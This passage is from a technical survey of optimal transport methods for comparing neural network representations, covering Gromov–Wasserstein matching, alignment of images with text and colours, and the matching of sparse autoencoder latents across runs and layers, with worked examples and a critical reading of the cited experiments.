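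They therefore tested a version that also fits a rotation for every pair of layers, alternating between solving for the unit plan and solving for the rotation. On the ten vision pairs, this raised the scores from a range of 0.149–0.588 to 0.580–0.850. Greedy matching with rotations scored only 0.283–0.596, but this baseline looks broken. Its diagonal score is exactly 0.50 for all ten pairs, which is the value that results if every layer is matched to the other network's first layer, or every layer to its last. A plausible cause is that this version's cost function is an unscaled reconstruction error, which can favour target layers with small activations. The comparison with the unrotated scores is more trustworthy, and it suggests that these models share a good deal of structure that unit matching misses. Fitting the rotations required too much computation for the language models, and once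 a method allows rotations, its output no longer shows which units correspond.

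## Matching by internal distances when there are no shared coordinates

Matching units by their tuning curves requires meaningful individual axes and activations from both networks on the same inputs. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance requires neither, because it compares the distances between points in one space with the distances between points in the other. The two spaces can therefore have different dimensions. The points are usually activation vectors for items such as images, words or colours, rather than for units.

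Let Dᵢₖ be the distance between points i and k in the first space, and D′ⱼₗ the distance between points j and l in the second. The problem is to

minimise Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² Pᵢⱼ Pₖₗ

over all transport plans P with the required marginals. A plan that sends i to j and k to l pays for any difference between the distance from i to k and the distance from j to l. A good plan therefore sends points that are far apart to points that are equally far apart. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the square root of the minimum, though some papers use the name for the minimum itself. *Shape-of-You* (2026), which looks for corresponding points on two instances of an object, uses absolute differences instead of squares.

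Rotating, reflecting or shifting either set of points changes none of its internal distances, so the result stays the same. The result is zero exactly when some pairing of the points preserves both their distances and their masses. But doubling every activation in a layer doubles every distance, so a layer and its doubled copy count as different unless the researcher rescales the distances first.

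### Three equidistant points

Two triangles, each made of three points with mass 1/3 at distance 1 from one another, can be matched by six one-to-one pairings. Every pairing preserves all the distances, so all six are optimal and the distance between the triangles is zero, but the correspondence is undetermined. If the corners of one triangle represent three English words and those of the other represent their French translations, a solver may return any of the six possible dictionaries.

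Now let both triangles have sides 1, 1.1 and 1.2. Only one pairing has zero cost, but the pairing that swaps the sides of length 1 and 1.1 has a cost of 4 × 0.1²/9, or about 0.004. A slight distortion of either triangle could give the wrong pairing the lowest cost. Unequal masses can also rule out pairings. If the corners of each equilateral triangle have masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only one pairing preserves them.

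Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. They treat two models as two coordinate systems on the same underlying surface of data. Distances and densities determine the correspondence if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no way of moving the points that preserves distances and densities. Data spread evenly over a sphere do not meet this condition, because every rotation is a symmetry. Adding one dense region rules out the rotations that move it, but not those about the axis through it. A second dense region off that axis leaves only one symmetry, a reflection, and a third, smaller region off the mirror plane removes it.

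An arbitrarily small change in the density can break every symmetry, so Syrota and colleagues conclude that the condition generically holds. When it holds, the true correspondence is the only optimum, though the triangle with unequal sides shows that other matchings may be nearly as good.

The theorem also assumes that both models assign the same distance to each pair of data points. Euclidean distances between activations often don't satisfy this, so Syrota and colleagues use each model to measure distances along the data surface instead. Contrastive losses, which pull related examples together and push others apart, make matching harder because they tend to spread representations evenly over a sphere, the most symmetric case.

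### Why solvers get stuck

In ordinary transport, any weighted average of two optimal plans is also optimal, but that isn't true here. For the equilateral triangles, averaging two perfect pairings that differ by one swap gives a plan with cost 2/9, and averaging all six gives a plan with cost 4/9. The cost is quadratic because it multiplies entries of P by one another, and it is non-convex because a plan halfway between two optimal plans can have a higher cost than either.

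A common solver, the conditional gradient method, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the cost of sending mass from each i to each j, given where the current plan sends everything else.
2. Solve an ordinary transport problem with those costs.
3. Move the current plan towards the solution, by whatever amount lowers the true cost most.

If the solver starts from the evenly spread plan on the two triangles, every entry has the same cost, 4/9, so all plans have the same total cost in step 2. The solver can then stop at the starting plan, even though six perfect pairings exist.

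When each side has N equally weighted points and only one-to-one pairings are allowed, this is the quadratic assignment problem. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. With ten points on each side, there are only 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough to check them all. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used this to test solvers against a known optimum when matching the ten CIFAR-10 classes between DINOv2 and a language model.

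| Solver | Classes matched correctly | Final cost | Runs that found the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 6.5% | 1.81 | 0% |
| Entropic Gromov–Wasserstein | 33.5% | 1.31 | 0% |
| FAQ, a local search method | 38.0% | 0.55 | 0% |
| MPOpt, from computer vision | 94.0% | 0.33 | 90% |
| Gurobi (commercial), and their own solver | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

The internal distances were good enough to identify every class, but the standard transport solver never found the correct matching. A poor match may therefore come from the solver rather than the representations. On larger problems, which were chosen to be favourable, the paper's own solver provably reached the optimum for up to 40 classes.

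The usual remedy is to try many starting points and keep the result with the lowest cost. *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) describes a more structured search. Its algorithm first aligns the two spaces roughly, then tries all 1,024 combinations of signs for ten leading directions. It finds a one-to-one pairing for each combination and keeps the pairing with the lowest Gromov–Wasserstein cost.

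### Adding a direct cost

Fused Gromov–Wasserstein transport combines the quadratic cost with an ordinary one:

minimise (1 − α) Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² Pᵢⱼ Pₖₗ + α Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ,

with α between 0 and 1. This requires some direct cost C between points in different spaces. One option is to compare each point's list of distances to all the others. In the triangle with sides 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the three corners have different lists, so ordinary transport on the lists finds the right pairing without any risk of a local optimum. In the equilateral triangle the lists are identical. Syrota and colleagues prove that the fused problem with this cost keeps the true correspondence as its only optimum whenever the data have no symmetry, even if some points share a list.

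Another option is to use a few known pairs to create shared coordinates. Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, describe every image by its similarities to a few hundred reference images, and every caption by its similarities to the matching reference captions. An ordinary cost then applies. In their experiments, adding the quadratic term, which compares internal distances, never improved retrieval. The best results came at or near α = 1, where that term has no weight.

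### Comparing layers on the same inputs

Sometimes both sets of activations come from the same inputs, so the correspondence between points is already known. The researcher then needs only the distance, not the plan. Minimising over plans can be a drawback here, because it allows activations from different inputs to be matched.

Suppose one layer groups four restaurant reviews by sentiment and another groups them by cuisine, with distance 1 within a group and 3 between groups. The two layers have the same internal geometry, so their Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero. If each review has to match itself, the cost is 2. A small distance therefore shows that two point clouds have similar shapes, but not that the layers encode the same information.

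Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, use the distance to divide a network into parts. They compute it for every pair of layers and look for blocks of layers that are close to one another and far from the rest.

The first test had a known answer. A three-block transformer received two numbers a and b and computed c₁ = (a + b) mod 59, then c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31, then c = (c₂ + b) mod 17. Training the blocks one at a time made c₁ available at the end of the first block and c₂ at the end of the second. Of 93 internal representations, the closest to c₁ was the output of block 1, at a distance of 0.02, and the closest to c₂ was the output of block 2, at 0.03, both of which are correct. The match for the final answer c was less clear, because nine representations, including the output of block 2, tied at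 about 0.04.

The distances between layers also formed roughly three groups, and Gao and colleagues note that they trained three functions. But the groups do not match the blocks. Each block contributes 31 representations, while one group runs from about the 20th to the 44th and also resembles the 52nd to the 72nd. The matching number is therefore weak evidence that the method found the three functions.

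They then fine-tuned BERT, a 12-block language model, to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews. A clustering algorithm split the blocks into two groups, 1–8 and 9–12, and the general pattern held across three random seeds. CKA, one of the rotation-invariant measures from the previous section, found similar groups, with more variation inside them.

To check the boundary, they froze the early blocks and trained only the later ones along with the classifier.

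| Blocks trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 97.87% |
| 8–12 | 97.47% |
| 9–12 | 97.43% |
| 10–12 | 97.19% |
| 11–12 | 96.70% |
| 12 only | 93.11% |

Training blocks 9–12 works nearly as well as training everything, as they predicted. But accuracy falls only slightly when block 9 is also frozen, and the steep drop comes when the number of trained blocks goes from two to one. The experiment supports the idea that later blocks do most of the adapting, but it gives little evidence of a boundary at block 9.

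A compression test has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues built a four-block model because the last four blocks stood out in the distances. The model scored 97.86%, but they built it from the first four blocks of the pretrained network and discarded the last four.

A large distance between two layers means the solver found no pairing that preserves their internal distances. The solver can stop at a local optimum, so the value it returns is an upper bound on the true distance. Gao and colleagues suggest that a large distance may reflect a highly nonlinear operation. It may also reflect a simple one, such as stretching the activations along one direction, which changes the distances while leaving every linear readout possible. Checking what a block computes requires other methods, such as changing its activations and observing the output.

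### Matching without known pairs

When the correspondence is unknown, the transport plan is the result, and researchers can score it against labels they hid from the solver. The clearest success so far involves colours. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita and colleagues (2023) had 426 people with typical colour vision rate how different pairs of colours look, with the pairs drawn from a set of 93 colours. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from their hex codes, the six-character codes for colours on web pages. For comparison, they also used distances in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB, and ratings from people with red-green colour blindness.

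For each comparison, they ran an entropic solver 500 times, with different values of ε and random starting plans, and kept the plan with the lowest cost. A colour counts as correctly matched if the plan sends more of its mass to the same colour than to any other. Chance accuracy is 1 in 93, or 1.08%.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Rank correlation of the distances | Colours matched correctly |
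|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% (85 of 93) |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% (4 of 93) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% (11 of 93) |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% (5 of 93) |

Unlike the matching, the correlations use the known labels. LAB correlates with human judgements almost as well as GPT-4 does, yet the solver matches almost none of its colours. Kawakita and colleagues take this as evidence that matching detects fine structure that correlation misses. That is plausible, but the gap between 91% and 4% probably exaggerates the difference in structure. Hues form a rough circle, so a rotated or reflected pairing may preserve most distances, and a modest distortion can make it fit better than the correct one. Nearly every colour is then matched wrongly. The score also counts near misses as errors, and these were common for GPT-3.5. The ratings are model outputs, so the result doesn't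 show how GPT-4 represents colours internally.

Matching images to text is harder. In their main test, Schnaus and colleagues averaged a vision model's activations over the images in each of ten classes, and a language model's over several descriptions of each class. Checking every pairing gave up to 80% correct matches on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, a similar dataset, against a chance level of 10%. Averaging the images by class requires knowing which ones belong together. When the researchers used automatically found clusters instead, the best combination of models labelled 51.1% of images correctly. They also matched larger sets of classes, but they chose sets whose distances they already knew agreed well between images and text, so those scores are weak evidence of how well the method works on arbitrary classes.

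Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, matched individual images and captions. Their method groups the images and the captions into 30 clusters each and matches the cluster centres by internal distances, a coarse version of the Gromov–Wasserstein problem. It then alternates between pairing items and fitting a rotation. They scored the result by the share of candidates that lie closer to an item than its true partner does, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. The average over 21 pairs of models was 0.154 on the MS COCO photographs and captions. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, scores 0.0006. The method thus recovers broad topics but seldom the exact caption. On CIFAR-10 it labelled 69.1% of images correctly, compared with 37.3% for the earlier clustering approach with the same combination of models.

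Kordes and Dorent got a much worse result on another captioned collection, Flickr30k. Without known pairs, Gromov–Wasserstein matching and two alternatives retrieved captions at close to the random rate. They attribute this to the geometry of the models rather than the algorithms, but the solver comparison above makes that hard to conclude. The two findings also conflict less than they appear to, because in a pool of 1,000 captions, a score of 0.154 puts the true caption behind about 154 others on average, so it could still rarely appear among the top ten.

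Without known pairs, it is hard to tell whether a match has worked. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, CKA explained 69% of the variance in the method's performance across several scientific fields, but computing CKA requires known pairs. Choosing the solution with the lowest objective value doesn't reliably identify a good match either, since the lowest of the 500 LAB solutions was the one that matched 4 colours out of 93.

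## Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

Matching units makes most sense when each unit responds to one thing, but many units respond to several. One unit in an image classifier, for example, may respond strongly to parts of both cats and cars. In a transformer's residual stream, the individual coordinates have no special role. Many interpretability researchers therefore match learned features instead, which they usually find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

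### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, the direction of the activation vector shows which one. When two are active together, they interfere, so superposition works best for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

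An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

h = TopK(Wx + b), x̂ = Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ + b′.

The encoder computes one number for every direction, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder sums the directions dⱼ, each weighted by hⱼ. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Each component j is called a latent and has an activation hⱼ and a decoder direction dⱼ. The full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary, which usually has many more latents than the layer has units. Instead of TopK, some SAEs use a threshold or a penalty on the total activation, which also keeps most latents at zero.

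Superposition can make two networks look less alike than they are. Suppose both represent the same six uncorrelated features with three units each. In one network, the units respond to features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. In the other, they respond to 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. Each unit shares one of its two features with its best match in the other network, so their correlation and the soft matching score are both 0.5. If an SAE recovered the six features in both networks, the soft matching score between the latents would be 1. A unit that mixes n features equally has a correlation of 1/√n with a unit that carries one of them, or about 0.58 for three features.

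### Whether latents match better than units

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla tested this first on toy networks whose features they knew. They generated data with 64 features, each active on 10% of inputs, and trained pairs of networks with 8, 16 or 32 units to reproduce the features. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, but they arranged their shared features differently. For almost every unit, the mix of features correlated at less than 0.5 with the closest mix in the other network.

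The researchers then trained an SAE with 64 latents on each network. Matching latents instead of units raised the soft matching score sharply for the 16-unit and 32-unit pairs. In the 32-unit pair, where both networks represent nearly all 64 features, the score came close to 1. In the 8-unit pair the score fell, perhaps because the two networks shared too few features.

Results were less uniform in real image classifiers. Longon and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet50 and two of a vision transformer on ImageNet, and compared an intermediate and a deep layer of each on 50,000 images. In the transformer, latents matched better than units in both layers, with the larger gain in the deep one. In ResNet50, latents matched better than units in the deep layer but worse in the intermediate one. Longon and colleagues propose that deeper layers hold sparser and more complex features, which are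 better suited to superposition. This explanation fits the results, but the features of a real network are unknown, and they acknowledge that the SAEs may be constructing new representations instead of untangling existing ones.

Linear regression generally predicted one network's units better from the other's latents than from the other's units. But it predicted latents from latents less well than units from units in every case except the 32-unit toy pair, which the researchers attribute to reconstruction errors in both networks' SAEs. These errors presumably lower soft matching scores too, so if the score rises, separating the features helped more than the errors hurt.

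Using latents also improved the prediction of fMRI responses in the ventral visual stream of people viewing photographs. The improvement for one person was 13.9% with ResNet50 and 3.5% with the transformer, and three other people showed similar patterns.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting weights learn partly different latents, and a larger SAE may divide one latent of a smaller SAE into several. Two papers use optimal transport to compare latents. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each latent as a distribution over the contexts that activate it, and solves a separate transport problem for each pair of latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) spreads mass over the latents themselves, so a single transport plan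 compares all the latents of two SAEs.

### A feature as a distribution over contexts

Cao and colleagues wanted to match features between different layers of one language model. Earlier methods compare decoder directions, but SAEs at different layers learn to reconstruct different activations, so their directions may not be comparable. Tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads) provide a link, because the same token has an activation vector at every layer. To find the partner of a feature at layer A among the features at layer B, the method works as follows:

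1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the 500 tokens on which each feature is most active.
2. Give each of these tokens a mass proportional to the feature's activation there, so that the masses add up to 1.
3. Place every token at the position of its activation vector in layer A, including the tokens that activate the layer B features. Layer A is the shared reference space.
4. Compute the centre of mass of each distribution and keep the 25 layer B features whose centres are closest to that of the layer A feature.
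5. Compute the transport cost from the layer A feature to each of the 25, with Euclidean distance as the cost between tokens, and choose the lowest.

Multiplying a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change its distance from other features, because step 2 rescales the activations. Two features can also be close even if they never fire on the same token, as long as they fire on tokens with similar activation vectors.

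Comparing only the centres of mass would miss some differences. Suppose one feature fires equally on contexts at 0 and 2 on a line, and another fires only on contexts at 1. Both have their centre at 1, but the optimal transport distance between the two distributions is 1.

The last step still matches each feature to its nearest partner. Transport determines the distance between two features, but it does not force the overall matching to use every feature.

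### Matching results

Cao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Two baselines, Feature Flow and SAE Match, compare decoder vectors. Feature Flow uses cosine similarity, and SAE Match uses Euclidean distance after rescaling. A third baseline, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one. For 100 sampled features per setup, a language model captioned each feature based on the tokens that activate it, then judged whether matched features had similar captions. The table gives the share of matches judged similar.

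| Layers matched | Transport | Feature Flow | SAE Match | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 11.6% |

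The gap is small on GPT-2 and large on Gemma. For distant layers, chaining the decoder-based matches through every layer in between gave only 4.4% to 11.2%.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the shared reference space rather than from transport. When Cao and colleagues replaced each distribution with its centre of mass, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 39.6% for Gemma's layers 12 and 25, and from 17.2% to 19.6% for GPT-2's layers 0 and 11. Transport was more accurate by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points in three other setups. Repeating the transport method with the same settings changed two of its accuracies by 4 points, so differences of this size mean little. With only one context per feature, which leaves nothing to transport, the method still beat every baseline in the table on all three Gemma pairs.

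The judging also favours methods that use contexts, because the captions describe the tokens that activate a feature. The transport method uses this information, and the decoder baselines don't. Another test replaced features with their matches and measured how well the model then predicted text, but it found little difference between the methods. In each Gemma setup, the prediction losses differed by at most 0.0003, and for layers 12 and 13 Feature Flow did marginally better than transport, despite finding about a third as many similar pairs. Either a wrong match does little harm or the test is too insensitive to detect the harm.

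The researchers checked the matches more directly using features involved in adding digits. They gave Gemma all 100 sums of two digits and drew each feature's activation on the equals sign as a 10-by-10 grid. A feature for "the first number is 5" appears as a single bright row. Ten volunteers, who did not know which method produced each match, rated the transport matches well above those from the decoder baselines and from a language model asked to choose. These ratings are better evidence of fine distinctions than the captions are. But the volunteers judged by the grids, so correlating the grids directly would have been a natural baseline to add.

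### Grouping the nodes of a circuit

The same distance can simplify feature circuits. A feature circuit is a graph of the features that contribute to one of a model's predictions, whose edges represent the influence of one feature on another. It can have hundreds of nodes, which researchers often group by hand into supernodes, each with a common meaning.

Cao and colleagues automate the sorting. Since the nodes come from many layers, the reference space now consists of each token's activation vectors from all layers, joined into one vector. The method computes the transport cost between every pair of nodes, then clusters the nodes with a standard algorithm. With plain Euclidean distance, layers with large activations probably contribute most of the distance between joined vectors.

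A language model tested the groups by describing a supernode from some of its features and then trying to tell the supernode's remaining features from an equal number of features outside it. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Circuits | Transport | Centres of mass only | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 50 nodes in 5 groups | 0.605 | 0.564 | 0.582 (language model) |
| GPT-2, 50 nodes in 5 groups | 0.688 | 0.670 | 0.690 (Feature Flow) |
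| Gemma, 200 nodes in 20 groups | 0.640 | 0.624 | 0.620 (SAE Match) |
| GPT-2, 200 nodes in 20 groups | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.720 (SAE Match) |

For grouping, transport does better than the centres of mass in all four rows, so the shape of the distributions seems to matter more for grouping than for matching. The gains are modest, and on Gemma the groups are still hard to recognise from their descriptions.

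The automatic groups look better in one example than these averages suggest. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin", they resemble the groups that people had made by hand. The researchers also looked for features that fall into the same supernode across many circuits. In circuits that continue numbered sequences, one such group detects opening brackets and another recognises repeated patterns.

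### Moving mass between latents

Suvorikova and colleagues compare two SAEs trained at the same place in the same model. They first rescale each latent so that its decoder direction has length 1. The latent's energy is then its mean squared activation, E[hⱼ²], where E denotes the average over the evaluation text. Its mass is its share of the total energy:

aⱼ = E[hⱼ²] / Σₗ E[hₗ²].

The cost depends on how closely two latents' activations agree over the same tokens:

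ρⱼₖ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]), cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ).

The activation similarity ρ is the cosine between the two tuning curves. It ranges from 0, when the latents never fire together, to 1, when their activations are proportional. An entropic solver then finds the plan P. Its total cost measures how much the dictionaries differ, and the ratio Pⱼₖ/aⱼ is the fraction of latent j's mass that goes to latent k. The total cost can also be split by latent, which shows the researcher which latents account for the difference. Soft matching is the special case in which every latent has the same mass.

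The choice of mass affects how the plan represents splitting, in which one SAE has a single latent where another has several. Suppose latent j in one SAE fires on every mention of a parent, while the other SAE has one latent for mothers and another for fathers. Each of these two latents has the same decoder direction as j and the same activations as j on the inputs where it fires. The mother latent has 0.64 of j's energy and the father latent has 0.36. The similarity between j and the mother latent is then 0.64/√(1 × 0.64) = 0.8, and the similarity between j and the father latent is 0.36/√(1 × 0.36) = 0.6.

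If these three latents are matched on their own, j sends 0.64 of its mass to the mother latent and 0.36 to the father latent, which are their shares of the energy. The marginals force this plan regardless of the cost, because j is the only source. If the mother and father latents had equal masses, j would send half to each. The total cost is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.544, even though both SAEs reconstruct the same activations. In a full dictionary, other latents also send and receive mass, so the fractions may not equal the energy shares.

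### Absorption

In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of the role of a more general one. Suppose one SAE has two latents, one for animal words and one for "dog", and both fire on "dog". In a second SAE, the animal latent does not fire on "dog", and the dog latent's direction includes the animal component. Using the second SAE's animal latent to detect animal words would therefore miss "dog".

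Training for sparsity can encourage absorption when it penalises total activation. If the animal and dog latents have perpendicular directions and each has activation 1 on the word "dog", their total activation is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of only √2 (about 1.41).

Suppose the animal latent in the first SAE has energy 1, of which 0.36 comes from "dog", and the dog latent has energy 0.36. In the second SAE, the animal latent has the remaining 0.64, and the dog latent has 0.72 because it carries both 0.36 contributions. The table shows the optimal plan in these units, without entropic smoothing.

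| | Second SAE: animals except "dog" (0.64) | Second SAE: "dog" with the animal component (0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| First SAE: animals (1) | 0.64, similarity 0.8 | 0.36, similarity 0.6 |
| First SAE: "dog" (0.36) | 0, similarity 0 | 0.36, similarity 1 |

The plan moves 36% of the animal latent's mass to the latent that absorbed part of it, equal to the share of its energy that was absorbed. If all four latents had equal mass, the optimal plan would pair the two animal latents with each other and the two "dog" latents with each other, and would not reveal the absorption. Suvorikova and colleagues prove the general result for latents that are matched in isolation and whose activations are proportional where they overlap. As with splitting, the result need not hold in a full dictionary.

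### What differs between SAEs trained on the same data

The experiments compare SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. The smallest language model, TinyStories-1M, writes simple children's stories. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs for it, each with 64 latents, and compared them on stories about animals and about family. With ε = 0.30, the average cost was 1.028 on animals and 1.054 on family, out of a maximum of 2. Smoothing accounts for part of this cost, since at this ε even an SAE compared with itself has a positive cost.

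The difference between topics was small but appeared in all 190 pairs of the 20 trained SAEs. About 64% of it came from changes in the latents' energies and the rest from changes in the costs. With equal masses, the difference was too small to separate from sampling noise. The larger models GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M showed no clear overall difference between the topics, partly because changes in energy and cost can cancel.

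Describing a match between two latents takes two fractions: the share of the first latent's mass that goes to the second, and the share of the second's mass that comes from the first. For example, latent 21 in one SAE and latent 13 in another both fire most on "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, latent 21 sends 98.75% of its mass to latent 13, but this makes up only 54.76% of what latent 13 receives. Latent 13 carries about 1.8 times as much mass, so latent 21 could supply at most about 55% of it. A yes-or-no answer to whether they are the same latent would hide that latent 21 accounts for most of latent 13's mass but not all of it.

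In the three larger models, SAE latents with high energy agreed across training runs much better than those with low energy. The researchers trained five SAEs with 3,072 latents and five with 6,144 on each model. They ranked the latents by energy on neutral text and divided them into groups holding about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total. The top group accounted for only 16–29% of the transport cost, while the bottom group accounted for 28–40%. A researcher who checks only the strongest latents would therefore overestimate how reproducible the dictionary is.

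Two details may exaggerate the contrast. The energy shares come from neutral text, but the costs come from the animal and family stories, where the bottom group may hold more than a tenth of the energy. Entropic smoothing also shifts mass towards high-energy targets, so a weak latent with an equally weak partner may lose part of its match.

### When two latents count as the same

Activation similarity is only one possible basis for the cost. Suvorikova and colleagues also consider decoder similarity, the cosine between dⱼ and dₖ, and causal similarity, which concerns what the latents do to the model's output. To measure the latter, they subtract a latent's contribution from the activation vector and record how the output changes:

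eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x)),

where a(x) is the layer's activation vector on input x and F is the rest of the model. Causal similarity is the average inner product of eⱼ and eₖ over inputs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Neither decoder similarity nor activation similarity constrains the other, even for SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Suppose the activations all lie along one direction, and one latent fires when they are weak and another when they are strong. Both latents have the same decoder direction but never fire together, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. If instead the activations always contain two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, and each direction has its own latent, the two latents always fire together. Their decoder similarity is then 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

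Causal similarity is related to the other two, but only under assumptions. If each latent's contribution is small enough for a first-order approximation, removing it changes the output by about −hⱼ(x) J dⱼ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's activations. If J is also the same for every input, then

causal similarity ≈ ρⱼₖ × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ).

To first order, the causal similarity is at most as large in magnitude as the activation similarity, because a cosine's magnitude is at most 1. This cosine is between the two directions' effects on the output, and it may differ greatly from the cosine between the directions themselves. The next table assumes a constant J.

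| Two latents | Decoder | Activation | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, never active together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular directions, always active together | 0 | 1 | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| A latent and the larger part of its 0.64/0.36 split | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nearly parallel directions, always active together, where the output depends only on their difference | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

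In a real language model, J varies with the input, so the bound needs a version of activation similarity that gives more weight to inputs where the latents' directions strongly affect the output. The first-order approximation can also fail badly. For example, if F(z) = z + Kz³ and the activation is 0, removing a contribution of 1 changes the output by −1 − K, but the approximation gives −1 however large K is.

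This definition of causal similarity compares effects input by input, so two latents that both make the word "mother" more likely, but on different inputs, have a causal similarity of zero. Someone interested in what latents do might still want to count them as the same. Cao and colleagues' distance could do so if the two sets of inputs have similar activation vectors, but the activation cost would put the latents as far apart as possible.

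The choice of cost can also change which latents match. In the absorption example, suppose the animal latent is twice as active as the dog latent on "dog", and the output is a single number that the animal direction raises and the dog direction lowers by the same amount per unit of activation. Under the activation cost, the first SAE's dog latent still sends all its mass to the second SAE's dog latent. But the second SAE's dog latent raises the output because its animal component is larger than its dog component, so the causal similarity between the two dog latents is −1. Under the causal cost, the optimal plan instead sends all of the first dog latent's mass to the second SAE's animal latent, which never fires on "dog". The dictionaries and inputs are the same under both costs, so whether the second SAE has "the same feature" depends on which cost the researcher chose.

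## What the theorems guarantee about a transport plan

Once researchers have fixed the points, their masses and the cost, they can use several theorems to judge how far to trust the resulting plan. Each theorem requires certain assumptions, and common uses of transport on neural networks violate some of them.

### Optimality

An exact solver returns a minimum-cost plan, and anyone can check that the plan is optimal without trusting the solver. If numbers fᵢ for the sources and gⱼ for the targets satisfy fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ Cᵢⱼ for every pair, then every valid plan has a cost of at least Σᵢ fᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼbⱼ, so a plan whose cost equals this bound must be optimal. In the first section's example with two sources and three targets, setting every f to 0 and g to (0, 1, 0) gives a lower bound of 1/3, which is the cost of the plan found there. Every finite transport problem has numbers that prove optimality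 in this way. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, lists these "dual certificates" among the theory's attractions. Gromov–Wasserstein transport is not a linear program, and its usual solvers provide no such proof.

An entropic plan usually doesn't minimize the transport cost. Suvorikova and colleagues measured the gap by comparing each of their five 64-latent SAEs with itself, where the minimum cost is zero. At ε = 0.30 the cost was about 0.38, and only 69% of the mass stayed on the correct latent. At ε = 0.10 nearly all of it did. But for larger SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, only 28–29% stayed at ε = 0.10, so a value of ε that is harmless for one model can badly blur the plan for another.

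### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

The Wasserstein distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but some other transport costs, such as correlation distance, violate the inequality. For example, three standardised tuning curves at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees have correlation distances of 0.29 between neighbours and 1 between the first and last, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29. Taking the square root of the total cost restores the inequality, because correlation distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between standardised curves.

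The entropic cost is not a distance either, since it is positive even when a dictionary is compared with itself. A common correction is to subtract the self-comparison costs. When Suvorikova and colleagues did this, their difference between animal and family stories barely changed for ε up to 0.30 but shrank by about 75% at ε = 0.60.

Cao and colleagues use Euclidean distance between tokens, so their feature distance obeys the triangle inequality within one reference space. But matching layer 5's features to layer 6's uses layer 5's space, and matching in the other direction uses layer 6's, so the distance between the same two features can depend on the direction. The triangle inequality does not apply to a mix of distances measured in different spaces.

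Even where the inequality holds, it constrains only distances, so chaining two optimal matches may not give an optimal match. Suppose three networks each have two units with tuning curves on a circle. Network A's units are tuned to 0 and 180 degrees, network B's to 80 and 260, and network C's to 160 and 340. The best match from A to B pairs 0 with 80 and 180 with 260, and the best match from B to C pairs 80 with 160 and 260 with 340. Chaining them pairs 0 with 160 and 180 with 340, which are each 160 degrees apart. The best match from A to C instead pairs 0 with 340 and 180 with 160, which are each 20 degrees apart.

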